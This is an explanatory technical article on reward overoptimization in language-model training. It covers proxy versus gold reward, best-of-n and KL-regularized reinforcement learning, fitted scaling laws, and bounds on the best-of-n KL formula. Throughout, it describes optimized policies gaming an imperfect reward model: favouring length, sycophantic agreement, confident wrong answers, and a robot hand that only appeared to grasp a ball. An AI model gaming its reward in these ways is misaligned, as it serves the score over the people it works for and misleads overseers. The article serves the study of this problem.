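# Analytic models of true reward as a function of optimization strength

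## Proxy reward, true reward and optimization strength

Reward overoptimization occurs when optimizing a language model too strongly for an imperfect measure of quality makes its answers worse. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and then favour the answers that score highest. Moderate optimization usually improves the answers. Past some point, the scores may keep rising while the answers get worse, an instance of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Researchers use mathematical models of overoptimization to try to predict whether this point exists and, if so, where it lies.

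### How a reward model gets its scores

The raw material is a set of comparisons. Annotators read a prompt and two responses to it, and mark the response they prefer. The usual statistical model of such choices, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, gives every response a score and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(response 1 beats response 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S₁ − S₂)))

A gap of zero gives even odds, a gap of one point gives 73% and a gap of two points 88%. To fit the scores, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, developers take a language model, attach a small output layer that produces a single number, and adjust the parameters until the formula assigns high probability to the choices the annotators actually made. (The quantity they minimize is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the comparisons.)

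The formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding ten points to every response's score changes none of the probabilities, so a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, and two reward models must be put on a common scale before their scores can be compared. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) did this by shifting each reward model's scores so that the unoptimized language model scored zero on average.

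### Why the score differs from what people want

Some of the difference between proxy and true reward is noise. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the worse response sometimes wins. When Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) drew 300,000 simulated labels from this formula in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless labels. A reward model also needs a fair number of comparisons to learn any signal. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

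More data reduces noise but does not remove other errors. The standard formula assumes that all annotators share one set of preferences, but real annotators differ in expertise, attention and values. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that ignoring these differences can bias the fitted reward. Annotators also judge by appearances. Gao and colleagues recall a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that only appeared to grasp a ball. A preference label records which response won but not why, as *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) notes, so a reward model can learn to reward any trait that tends to accompany winning. The best-known example is length. Longer responses are over-represented among the preferred ones, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), so a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Another example is agreement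 with the user. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), even an idealized reward model with unlimited data and capacity favours agreement if the raters favour responses that affirm their own stance.

Even good reward models have such biases. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including the leader of the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Their accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by 22.6% on average when that answer included an expression of uncertainty. An older model favoured long answers, as expected, but several newer ones, trained on data that developers had curated to remove that preference, penalized length and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. The error in a reward score therefore depends on what the response looks like, so a selection procedure can find it, and it is unlikely to behave like a random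 number added to each response.

### Two rewards and the error between them

The *gold reward*, R, is the quantity one wants to increase. The *proxy reward*, S, is the score the procedure optimizes. Their difference is the *error*, ε = S − R, so a positive error means the proxy overrates a response.

Theory can leave R abstract, but an experiment has to measure it. Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, using its judgments as labels to train smaller proxies and its scores as R. Aouad and colleagues used the same setup with a 70-billion-parameter judge. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, used tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a checker can mark an answer right (R = 1) or wrong (R = 0). Using a large reward model as the judge is convenient, but as Gao and colleagues point out, it leaves any gap between human labels and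 human intentions out of the experiment.

The *reference policy* is the language model before optimization, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Suppose someone asks whether rice that stood on the counter overnight is safe to eat, and the reference policy produces five responses (the scores are invented):

| Response | S | R | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Yes, it's fine." | 1 | 1 | 0 |
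| B: "Probably not." | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| C: "No", with a brief reason | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| D: "No", with the reason and storage advice | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| E: a long, confident essay claiming that reheating makes it safe | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The proxy ranks the first four correctly and goes badly wrong on the fifth.

### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

*Best-of-n*, the simplest way to use a reward model, draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy score. It does not change the language model's weights, but it uses more computation per query. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques.

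With all five responses on the table, best-of-5 returns E, with a proxy score of 6 and a gold reward of 2. For best-of-2, consider the ten possible pairs. E wins the four pairs it belongs to, D wins three, C two and B one, so the average gold reward is (4×2 + 3×5 + 2×4 + 1×3)/10 = 3.4. The same count for every n gives:

| n | Average S of the selected response | Average R of the selected response |
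|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

Choosing between two responses helps, because it mostly screens out the poor ones. Choosing among five is worse than not choosing at all. (Averaging over all subsets of one pool is also how experimenters estimate best-of-n performance, with pools of thousands of responses.)

Reinforcement learning changes the weights of the model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and the objective becomes

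average S − K/λ

where K, defined below, measures how far the policy has moved, and a larger λ makes movement cheaper. This is *KL-regularized reinforcement learning*. Its exact solution has a simple form, which Liu and colleagues write out: multiply the reference probability of each response by exp(λS) and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. The result is the *exponentially tilted policy*, and λ is the *tilt strength*. Practical algorithms only approximate it.

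If the reference policy produced only the five rice responses, each with probability 1/5, a tilt of λ = 0.3 would raise average gold reward from 3.0 to about 3.17, and λ = 1 would lower it to about 2.84. The problem with response E does not depend on the optimization method.

### KL divergence

The *KL divergence*, K, is the average of the logarithm of the ratio between the optimized and the reference probability of a response, with the average taken over the optimized policy's own outputs:

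K = Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / p₀(y) )

Here p₀ is the reference policy, p the optimized one, and the sum runs over all responses y. Natural logarithms give the result in *nats*. (One nat is about 1.44 bits.)

Take a model with only two possible responses, one good and one bad, each with reference probability 0.5. Optimization raises the good one to 0.9. Then

K = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

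If the good response scores one point higher on the proxy, the tilt that produces this policy is λ = ln 9 ≈ 2.2, since the odds have moved from 1:1 to 9:1. A policy that always gives the good response would have a KL divergence of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats from the reference policy. The divergence is larger when the response starts out rare. If the reference policy produces a response once in a thousand times, a policy that always gives it has a divergence of ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats.

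KL divergence is not strictly a distance, because swapping the two policies in the calculation above gives 0.51 nats instead of 0.37. It also grows roughly with the square of a small change in the policy. Raising the probability of the good response from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a divergence of 0.020 nats, and raising it to 0.7, twice as far, gives 0.082, about four times as much. For this reason Gao and colleagues plotted their results against the square root, d = √K, which behaves more like a distance.

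### Three measures of optimization strength

*Optimization strength* is how strongly a procedure favors high proxy scores. It can be measured by n, K or λ, because within a given method, raising any of them raises the expected proxy score or leaves it unchanged. The operator sets the sample count n, and the compute needed grows with it, but n has no direct meaning for a model trained by reinforcement learning. The tilt strength λ is the natural parameter for KL-regularized training, but its size depends on the units of the proxy, so if every score is doubled, half the λ gives the same policy. K describes the optimized policy, not the procedure, so one can compute it for any optimized policy. For best-of-n, a standard formula gives K from n alone.

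That generality makes K the usual horizontal axis, but equal K does not mean equal pressure on the proxy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar effect. They explain that a policy can change in ways unrelated to reward, which increases K without improving reward, while a well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal and add little to K. K therefore works well for ordering the stages of one method, but using it to compare methods requires care.

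The *win rate*, a related quantity used in evaluations, is the probability that an optimized response outscores a fresh response from the reference policy.

### The curve and the question

Gao and colleagues measured how gold reward changes with optimization strength, for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and found the pattern of the rice example on a large scale. At first both rewards rise, the proxy faster than the gold. Gold reward then flattens, peaks and declines while proxy reward keeps rising. *Overoptimization* is the stretch after the peak, where more optimization raises proxy reward but lowers gold reward. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but poorly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model gets higher proxy reward even on new prompts, but proxy reward was the wrong objective.

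An imperfect proxy does not necessarily produce this curve. If the proxy overrates every response by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, so best-of-n picks the same response that the gold reward would have picked. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives this example and lists the curve shapes that theorists have found possible: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement.

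How S and R vary together across the reference policy's responses decides between them. Best-of-n and exponential tilting both use only a response's proxy score. They make high-scoring responses more frequent and low-scoring ones rarer, but don't change the relative frequencies of responses with the same score. The gold reward after optimization is therefore a weighted average of the mean gold reward at each level of S, and stronger optimization shifts the weight towards the highest levels. A low average error over all responses, or high accuracy on held-out comparisons, is little evidence of how the gold reward behaves at those levels. At n = 64, about half of the selected responses come from the highest-scoring 1%, as Gui and colleagues point out.

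Replacing the score with its *rank*, u, is often convenient. The rank is the fraction of reference responses that score no higher, and it runs from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The mean gold reward at rank u is the *calibration curve*, Q(u). For the five rice responses, its values are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 2 in order of increasing rank, and best-of-5 performs poorly because of the drop at the end.

| Symbol | Meaning |
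|---|---|
| S | proxy reward, the score that the procedure optimizes |
| R | gold reward, the quantity one wants |
| ε | error, S − R |
| u | rank of S among reference responses, from 0 to 1 |
| Q(u) | calibration curve, mean R at rank u |
| n | number of samples in best-of-n |
| K | KL divergence from the reference policy, in nats |
| d | √K |
| λ | tilt strength |

The question for the theory is which assumptions about the joint distribution of S and R make gold reward keep rising, level off or fall as optimization gets stronger. The answer depends largely on how common extreme errors are and on whether ε is independent of R or tends to be larger for bad responses than for good ones. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, and *light-tailed* otherwise. Strong optimization selects responses with extreme scores, so its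 effect on gold reward depends on whether a very high S more often comes from a very good response or from a very large error.

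## The curves measured in 2022 and the formulas fitted to them

Much of the theory of overoptimization is an attempt to explain two formulas that Gao and colleagues fitted to their measurements in 2022, one for best-of-n and one for reinforcement learning. Each gives the average gold reward as a function of d = √K and has two adjustable coefficients.

### The experiment

Measuring a whole curve with human judges would have taken a very large number of labels, because the effects are small and a fit needs many points. The researchers instead used a 6-billion-parameter gold model from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 models to follow instructions. Most runs started from a 1.2-billion-parameter reference policy that the researchers had fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations.

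The gold model scored pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the response with the higher score always counted as preferred, so the labels contained no random noise. This gave 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained the proxies on 90,000 of them and kept the rest as a test set. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. (Two smaller ones did barely better than chance, and the researchers left them out.)

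The researchers then optimized against the proxies using best-of-n sampling, with n as high as 60,000, and reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes the policy in many small steps, and they set the KL penalty to zero in most runs. They also rescaled gold reward to have a variance of one.

The published curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter proxy selected "A sponge" at n = 10, with a gold reward of 0.48. At n = 100 it selected a description of a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a gold reward of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it selected an answer about potholes, with a gold reward of 0.55. The gold model therefore scored the pothole answer above the usual answer,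 a sponge, so even the gold reward in this experiment only approximates what a person would want.

### The two formulas and their peaks

For best-of-n, the fitted formula is

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it is

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two formulas and vary with the reward model. In the first formula, gold reward starts with slope α, and the loss βd² gradually overtakes the gain. In the second, the loss grows more slowly because ln d flattens as d increases.

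The peak is where the derivative equals zero. For best-of-n the derivative is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at

d = α/(2β), with height R = α²/(4β)

(A figure caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the derivative is α − β − β ln d, so the peak lies at

d = exp(α/β − 1), with height R = βd

Past the peak, the best-of-n curve is back at zero at twice the peak distance, and the reinforcement learning curve at e ≈ 2.7 times the peak distance. Since K = d², these points lie at 4 and 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. An example with invented coefficients:

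| | Best-of-n, α = 1, β = 0.2 | Reinforcement learning, α = 0.5, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| K at the peak | 6.25 nats | 20 nats |
| Gold reward at the peak | 1.25 | 0.90 |
| K where the whole gain is lost | 25 nats | 148 nats |

In this example, gold reward under best-of-n peaks at about 1,400 samples. It would still be 1.16 at 60,000 samples, and the whole gain would be lost at about 200 billion samples. Gold reward declines very slowly after the peak because K grows only with the logarithm of n.

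### How the researchers chose the formulas

Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trying candidates on all of their curves and keeping the ones that fitted and extrapolated best, rather than deriving them.

The best-of-n formula has stronger support than the reinforcement learning formula because it predicted new data. The researchers chose it after measuring only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new part of the curve well. But this 60-fold increase in n raised d only from 2.4 to 3.2, so the test was less demanding than it might appear from the sample counts. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the formula to the low-KL part of each curve and checked it against the rest, but they had already seen the rest when they chose the formula.

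The reinforcement learning formula also has a known defect. Its slope, α − β − β ln d, grows without limit as d approaches zero, which would make the first tiny step away from the reference policy infinitely efficient. The researchers say that the formula probably fails near the origin. They tried two replacements with a finite slope there:

- d(α − β ln(1 + d)), which extrapolated substantially worse. Replacing the 1 with a fitted constant would have added a third coefficient.
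- d(α − βd^γ), a power law, which also needs a third coefficient. The best fits had small values of γ.

A power law with small γ is nearly the same as the logarithmic formula they kept. When γ is small, d^γ ≈ 1 + γ ln d, so the expression in brackets becomes (α − β) − βγ ln d, which is a constant minus a multiple of ln d. Setting γ = 1 gives the best-of-n formula. The two published formulas can therefore be seen as members of one family, one with γ near 0 and the other with γ = 1, and a successful theory would have to explain why the two methods have such different values of γ.

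The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score. Under best-of-n it looks almost linear in d, but it bends slightly, and a linear fit did poorly. The formulas used for gold reward gave much smaller values of β when fitted to the proxy score, and their extrapolations were below the proxy scores measured at high KL. A theory that starts from the joint distribution of S and R has to reproduce both the gold and proxy curves, so the proxy curve is an additional test of it.

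### What changes the coefficients

Larger reward models overoptimize less. In the best-of-n formula, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, and β fell as the proxy grew. In the reinforcement learning formula, a single value of α worked for every size, so only β had to vary. Gao and colleagues used these trends to predict peak gold rewards for different proxy sizes. However, the location of the reinforcement learning peak is very sensitive to β, because β appears in an exponential. In the example above, lowering β from 0.20 to 0.15 would move the peak from 20 nats to 106.

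More training data also raised gold reward and reduced the later decline, but the coefficients showed no clear trend with data size. The improvement depended on the number of distinct comparisons. Going through the same data four times left gold reward unchanged, while one pass over four times as much data improved it substantially.

Aouad and colleagues later measured how the height of the best-of-n peak depends on the number of comparisons, M, which they varied from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any n up to 8,192. For their smallest proxy, with 0.6 billion parameters, the formula a + b√(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A formula linear in ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%, while formulas linear in √M or M did far worse. With noiseless labels, √(ln M) had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies. √(ln M) rises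 only from 2.5 to 3.6 over the whole range, so each further improvement takes many times more data than the last.

Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, whatever their size and training data. Their evidence for this was weak, and a later experiment makes it doubtful as a general rule. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge which of two stories was better, using labels from a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often on held-out pairs than judges that answered directly, but policies trained against the direct judges reached higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning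 itself may not be the cause, but in either case the judges that were more accurate on a fixed set of pairs were not better targets for optimization.

Gao and colleagues compared their usual policy with a larger one of 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. They tested only two sizes, so they could not rule out a trend with policy size.

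### The effect of a KL penalty

A KL penalty is the usual protection against overoptimization, but in these experiments it worked no better than early stopping. Runs with different penalties followed the same curve of gold reward against K, and a stronger penalty only made training settle at an earlier point on it. At a given K, the penalized runs had higher proxy scores but no measurably higher gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

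Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) got results compatible with this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using proxies trained on comparisons in which 25% of the labels were wrong. With a single reward model, a penalty weight 1/λ of 0.2 prevented the decline but significantly reduced the gold reward, as one would expect if the penalty stopped training too soon. They also trained five reward models from different random seeds and optimized either the lowest of the five scores or the average score minus a term for disagreement. A penalty weight of 0.01 was then enough to prevent the decline, with no notable loss of gold reward. Combining several reward models changes the proxy itself, so it can improve the curve as well as the stopping point.

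### Training in rounds

Developers often repeat the whole process: they collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses, train a new reward model and optimize again. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds. Each round then gains (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), and all k rounds together gain

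R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

This is βd ln k more than a single run over the same distance. In the reinforcement learning example above, four rounds would add 1.24 to the single-run peak of 0.90.

The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up, so that k rounds of length d/k take the policy a distance d from where it started. The researchers based the second assumption on their observation that K grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, which means that d grew roughly in proportion to the steps.

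The formula cannot hold for arbitrarily many rounds. For a fixed d, the predicted reward grows without limit as k increases, because shorter rounds stay closer to zero, where the slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail below some minimum distance per round, but did not know what that distance was.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but for most methods the gains diminished after the third round. By contrast, the formula would give the same gain in every round if each round stopped at its own peak.

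The best approach in these experiments pooled the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the policy from its original version each time. The benefit then came from a better reward model, which contradicts the first assumption, and the distances did not accumulate. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, as assumed in the formula, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover. Its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Every round lasted 6,000 steps, whether or not gold reward had already peaked, so this is not a clean test of the formula. It does show that a new reward model may not repair a policy that has already overoptimized.

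### Later measurements of the curve

The rise and fall has appeared in several other settings. Coste and colleagues reproduced it with open models, using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold model and up to 12,500 samples. In experiments by Raychev and colleagues, one policy's gold rating rose to 803 on an Elo scale, like the one used in chess, then fell to 501 by the end of training.

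Overoptimization also appears when there is no separate reward model. Direct alignment methods, such as the well-known direct preference optimization (DPO), train the policy directly on preference pairs. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods on summarization with policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. In place of gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset. This rate generally rose and then fell as K increased. The smallest policy began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under one of the methods. Policy size mattered more than in the 2022 experiment, perhaps because the policy also serves as the reward model in these methods.

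The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in K. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well, so the data are not enough to choose between the two published forms. *RePO* (2025) fitted the reinforcement learning formula with d replaced by the average gap in implied reward between preferred and rejected responses. Many smooth curves with a single peak can fit data like these, so a good fit is weak evidence for the logarithm.

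Other results do not show the 2022 shape. In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), a baseline reward model produced the usual rise and fall under PPO, but under best-of-n with a small Gemma model, gold reward decreased as K increased. The formula can describe this decrease only if α is negative or close to zero. *APLOT* (2025) reports that, for a reward model trained with a new method, gold reward as scored by a 27-billion-parameter model rose steadily as K increased from 0 to 5 nats.

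Gui and colleagues looked for declines in correctness, as marked by a checker. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses per prompt, declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. In a separate test on mathematics problems, with 256 responses each, no reward model given both the question and the answer produced a statistically supported decline. Correctness clearly declined when they removed the question from one reward model's input. It then peaked at n = 4 instead of n = 64, and by n = 256 it had fallen by 6 percentage points.

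K reaches only 2.5 nats in these pools with 32 responses and 4.5 with 256, compared with 10 in the 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues. A curve that is still rising at the end of such a pool may therefore turn down at larger K.

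## KL divergence and win rate of best-of-n sampling

The KL divergences given so far for best-of-n, such as 2.5 nats for 32 samples and 10 nats for 60,000, all come from the formula K = ln n − (n−1)/n. The formula for the win rate on the proxy score is n/(n+1). Neither formula depends on the prompt, the language model or the reward model. But in general both give only upper bounds, as *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves, and they can be far too high for short answers.

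### Deriving the two formulas

If each possible response to a prompt is very improbable under the reference policy and has a different proxy score, the rank u of a random response is uniform between 0 and 1. For example, u has a 30% chance of being below 0.3.

Best-of-n returns the highest-ranked of n independent draws. The highest rank is at most u only if all n draws have a rank of at most u, and each of them does with probability u. Therefore

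P(highest rank ≤ u) = uⁿ

Differentiating gives the density of the selected response's rank, the *rank density*:

n·u^(n−1)

A single draw has density 1 at every rank, so the rank density of best-of-n is also the factor by which it multiplies the probability of a response at rank u. For n = 4, this factor is 4 at the top, 0.5 at the median and 0.004 at rank 0.1.

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected responses:

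K = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · ln(n·u^(n−1)) du

The logarithm splits into ln n, which is constant, and (n−1) ln u:

K = ln n + (n−1) ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · ln u du

Integrating by parts, the remaining integral is uⁿ ln u, which is zero at both ends, minus the integral of u^(n−1), which is 1/n. The integral therefore equals −1/n, and

K = ln n − (n−1)/n

For the win rate, a fresh response from the reference policy scores below a response of rank u with probability u. Averaging over the selected responses gives

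win rate = ∫₀¹ u · n·u^(n−1) du = n/(n+1)

The same result follows from symmetry. Suppose we draw n + 1 responses, give n of them to best-of-n and use the other as the opponent. Each response is equally likely to have the highest proxy score, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1). This win rate is measured by proxy score, so it keeps rising with n even when gold reward falls.

| n | K (nats) | d = √K | Win rate | Half of the selected responses come from the top |
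|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 80% | 16% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 94.1% | 4.2% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 98.5% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 99.9% | 0.07% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 99.998% | 0.001% |

For large n, doubling n adds about 0.69 nats of KL divergence. In OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022), Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao report that reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to decline, in settings such as summarization. Best-of-n would need about 1.3 billion samples to reach 20 nats.

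### Comparison with a score threshold

A procedure that always returned a response from the top 1/n of the distribution would have a KL divergence of exactly ln n. For large n, best-of-n has a divergence almost one nat smaller, because about 37% of the time none of its n samples is in the top 1/n, and it returns a lower-ranked response.

Beirami and colleagues also analyzed rewind-and-repeat, which draws responses until one reaches a chosen score. If a fraction f of reference responses reaches that score, the procedure takes 1/f draws on average, its KL divergence is ln(1/f) and its win rate is 1 − f/2. Matching the win rate of best-of-n requires f = 2/(n+1), or (n+1)/2 draws on average. For large n, rewind-and-repeat needs about half as many draws as best-of-n, but its KL divergence is about 0.3 nats higher.

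### Where the formula came from

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) used the KL formula to compare best-of-n with PPO, giving it in a footnote without a derivation or conditions. At the same average reward, human labelers judged the two about equally good, but the PPO policy had moved further from the reference policy.

Hilton and Gao stated in a 2022 OpenAI post that the formula is exact if the distribution has no point masses, meaning that no single response has a probability above zero. Beirami et al. describe the assumption that responses are improbable as implicit in that derivation, but Hilton and Gao stated it explicitly in this stronger form. Several later experimental papers, including those by Gao et al. and Coste et al., treated the formula as an equality.

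Language models do have point masses. A response is a finite string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each string the model can produce has a positive probability. The derivation can therefore fail in two ways:

- **Repeated responses.** If the model often gives the same answer, many of the n draws are copies, and a copy cannot improve on the original.
- **Tied scores.** Different responses can have the same score. A checker that marks answers right or wrong gives only two scores, however many different answers the model can write.

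### An example with two responses

Beirami and colleagues showed how large the error can be with a model that has only two possible responses, one good and one bad, each with probability 1/2. Best-of-n returns the bad response only if all n draws are bad, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. The true divergence is

K = ln 2 − h(2⁻ⁿ)

where h(x) = −x ln x − (1−x) ln(1−x), the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x. As n grows, h(2⁻ⁿ) shrinks to zero and K approaches its ceiling of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, the divergence of a policy that always gives the good response.

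The win rate also has a ceiling, which is 0.75 if a tie counts as half a win, because the good response beats a fresh draw half of the time and ties with it the other half.

| n | True K | K from the formula | True win rate | Win rate from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 71.9% | 80% |
| 16 | 0.69 | 1.84 | 75.0% | 94.1% |
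| 64 | 0.69 | 3.17 | 75.0% | 98.5% |

The formula for K grows without limit, so its error does too. The win-rate formula is off by at most 25 percentage points in this example.

The same arithmetic applies whenever a checker marks answers right or wrong and best-of-n chooses at random among those that pass. If 30% of the reference model's answers pass, K cannot exceed ln(1/0.3) ≈ 1.2 nats and the win rate cannot exceed 85%, even if no two answers are identical.

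### Why both formulas are upper bounds

Place the possible responses along the rank line from 0 to 1 in order of score, giving each an interval as wide as its reference probability. Best-of-n returns the response on the interval from a to b when the highest of n uniform random numbers falls there, which has probability bⁿ − aⁿ. The true divergence is therefore

K = Σ (bⁿ − aⁿ) · ln( (bⁿ − aⁿ) / (b − a) )

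with one term for each response. The formula instead uses the rank density, which rises from the left end of each interval to the right. It treats the interval as if it held a series of ever better responses, when in fact it holds one response.

Beirami and colleagues calculated the resulting error exactly. Each response contributes the probability that best-of-n returns it times the KL divergence between the rank density within its interval and a uniform density there. A KL divergence cannot be negative, so the formula never underestimates the true value. A similar comparison within each interval shows that the win rate is at most n/(n+1).

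This proof assumes a finite number of responses with distinct scores. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, a response to an earlier version of the work by Beirami and colleagues, Mroueh (2024) proved the KL bound without either restriction. His proof generates the scores from exponentially distributed random numbers. The distribution of the highest of n such numbers has a KL divergence of exactly ln n − (n−1)/n from the distribution of a single one. Converting the numbers into scores, and the scores into responses, can merge distinct values but not separate identical ones, so by the data processing inequality it cannot increase the divergence. The divergence equals the bound if the scores have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function and each score belongs to only one response, which requires infinitely many responses.

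Mroueh's method also bounds other measures of distance between the two policies. For example, the KL divergence with the policies swapped is at most n − 1 − ln n, which is 59 nats for n = 64, compared with 3.2 in the usual direction. The swapped divergence is larger because best-of-n makes low-ranked responses almost impossible. At n = 64, it multiplies the probability of a response at the median rank by about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸. The optimized policy can therefore have a small K and still almost never produce the reference policy's typical responses.

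The bound extends to *blockwise* best-of-n, which draws n continuations of a fixed length, keeps the best one and continues from it. Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL divergence of this method is at most the expected number of blocks times the bound for ordinary best-of-n. With n = 4 and ten blocks, the divergence is therefore at most 6.4 nats.

Recent theoretical work has adopted the inequality. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) lists the formula as an upper bound, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses that bound in a proof.

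### When the formula for K is accurate

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula exceeds the true K by at most

2n(n−1)·C

where C is the probability that two independent draws from the reference policy are the same response. C is never larger than δ, the probability of the most likely response, so the formula is accurate whenever n²δ is much smaller than 1. Among n draws there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so the bound is four times the expected number of identical pairs.

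To guarantee an error below 0.1 nats, C must be below about 1 in 80,000 for n = 64 and below 1 in 20 million for n = 1,000. Long responses normally meet this requirement easily. If the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 1/2, a 100-token response has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰.

The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. Suppose the reference policy has 10,000 equally likely responses with distinct scores. At n = 1,000, the bound allows an error of 200 nats, but summing the terms directly gives an error of about 0.0004 nats. The error reaches 0.04 nats at n = 10,000 and 1.3 nats at n = 100,000. In this example, the error is small when n is small compared with the number of responses.

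For large n, the error depends on θ, the reference probability of the highest-scoring response, or the combined probability if several responses tie. As n grows, K rises towards ln(1/θ) but never exceeds it, while the formula keeps growing with ln n. Once nθ is large, the error is therefore about ln(nθ) − 1, which increases without limit.

The true K can also rise in steps. In another example by Beirami and colleagues, the best of five responses has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the other four are equally likely. At n = 100, best-of-n almost always returns the second-best response, so K is only about 1.4 nats, while the formula gives 3.6. K rises again as n approaches 10,000, when the best response begins to appear regularly among the samples, and levels off at 9.2 nats. A very likely response therefore makes the formula inaccurate only over the range of n in which best-of-n often selects it.

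The win-rate formula holds under a weaker condition than the formula for K. Its error is at most (n−1)C/2, so it is accurate when nδ is small. As n grows, the error approaches θ/2, so if the best response has a probability of 10%, the win rate cannot exceed 95%.

### Estimating K from the selected responses

θ is usually unknown, because the highest-scoring response may never have turned up. But a developer can always calculate the reference probability of the response that best-of-n returned, by multiplying its token probabilities. Beirami and colleagues based an estimator on this probability, written here as q:

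K̂ = (1 − s)·[ ln n + (n−1) ln(1−q) − (n−1)/n ] + s·ln(s/q), where s = 1 − (1−q)ⁿ

Here s is the probability that a response of probability q appears at least once in n draws. The estimator assumes that the returned response is the highest-scoring one, calculates its contribution exactly, and treats all the others as continuous. K̂ is close to the usual formula when nq is very small and close to the ceiling, ln(1/q), when nq is large.

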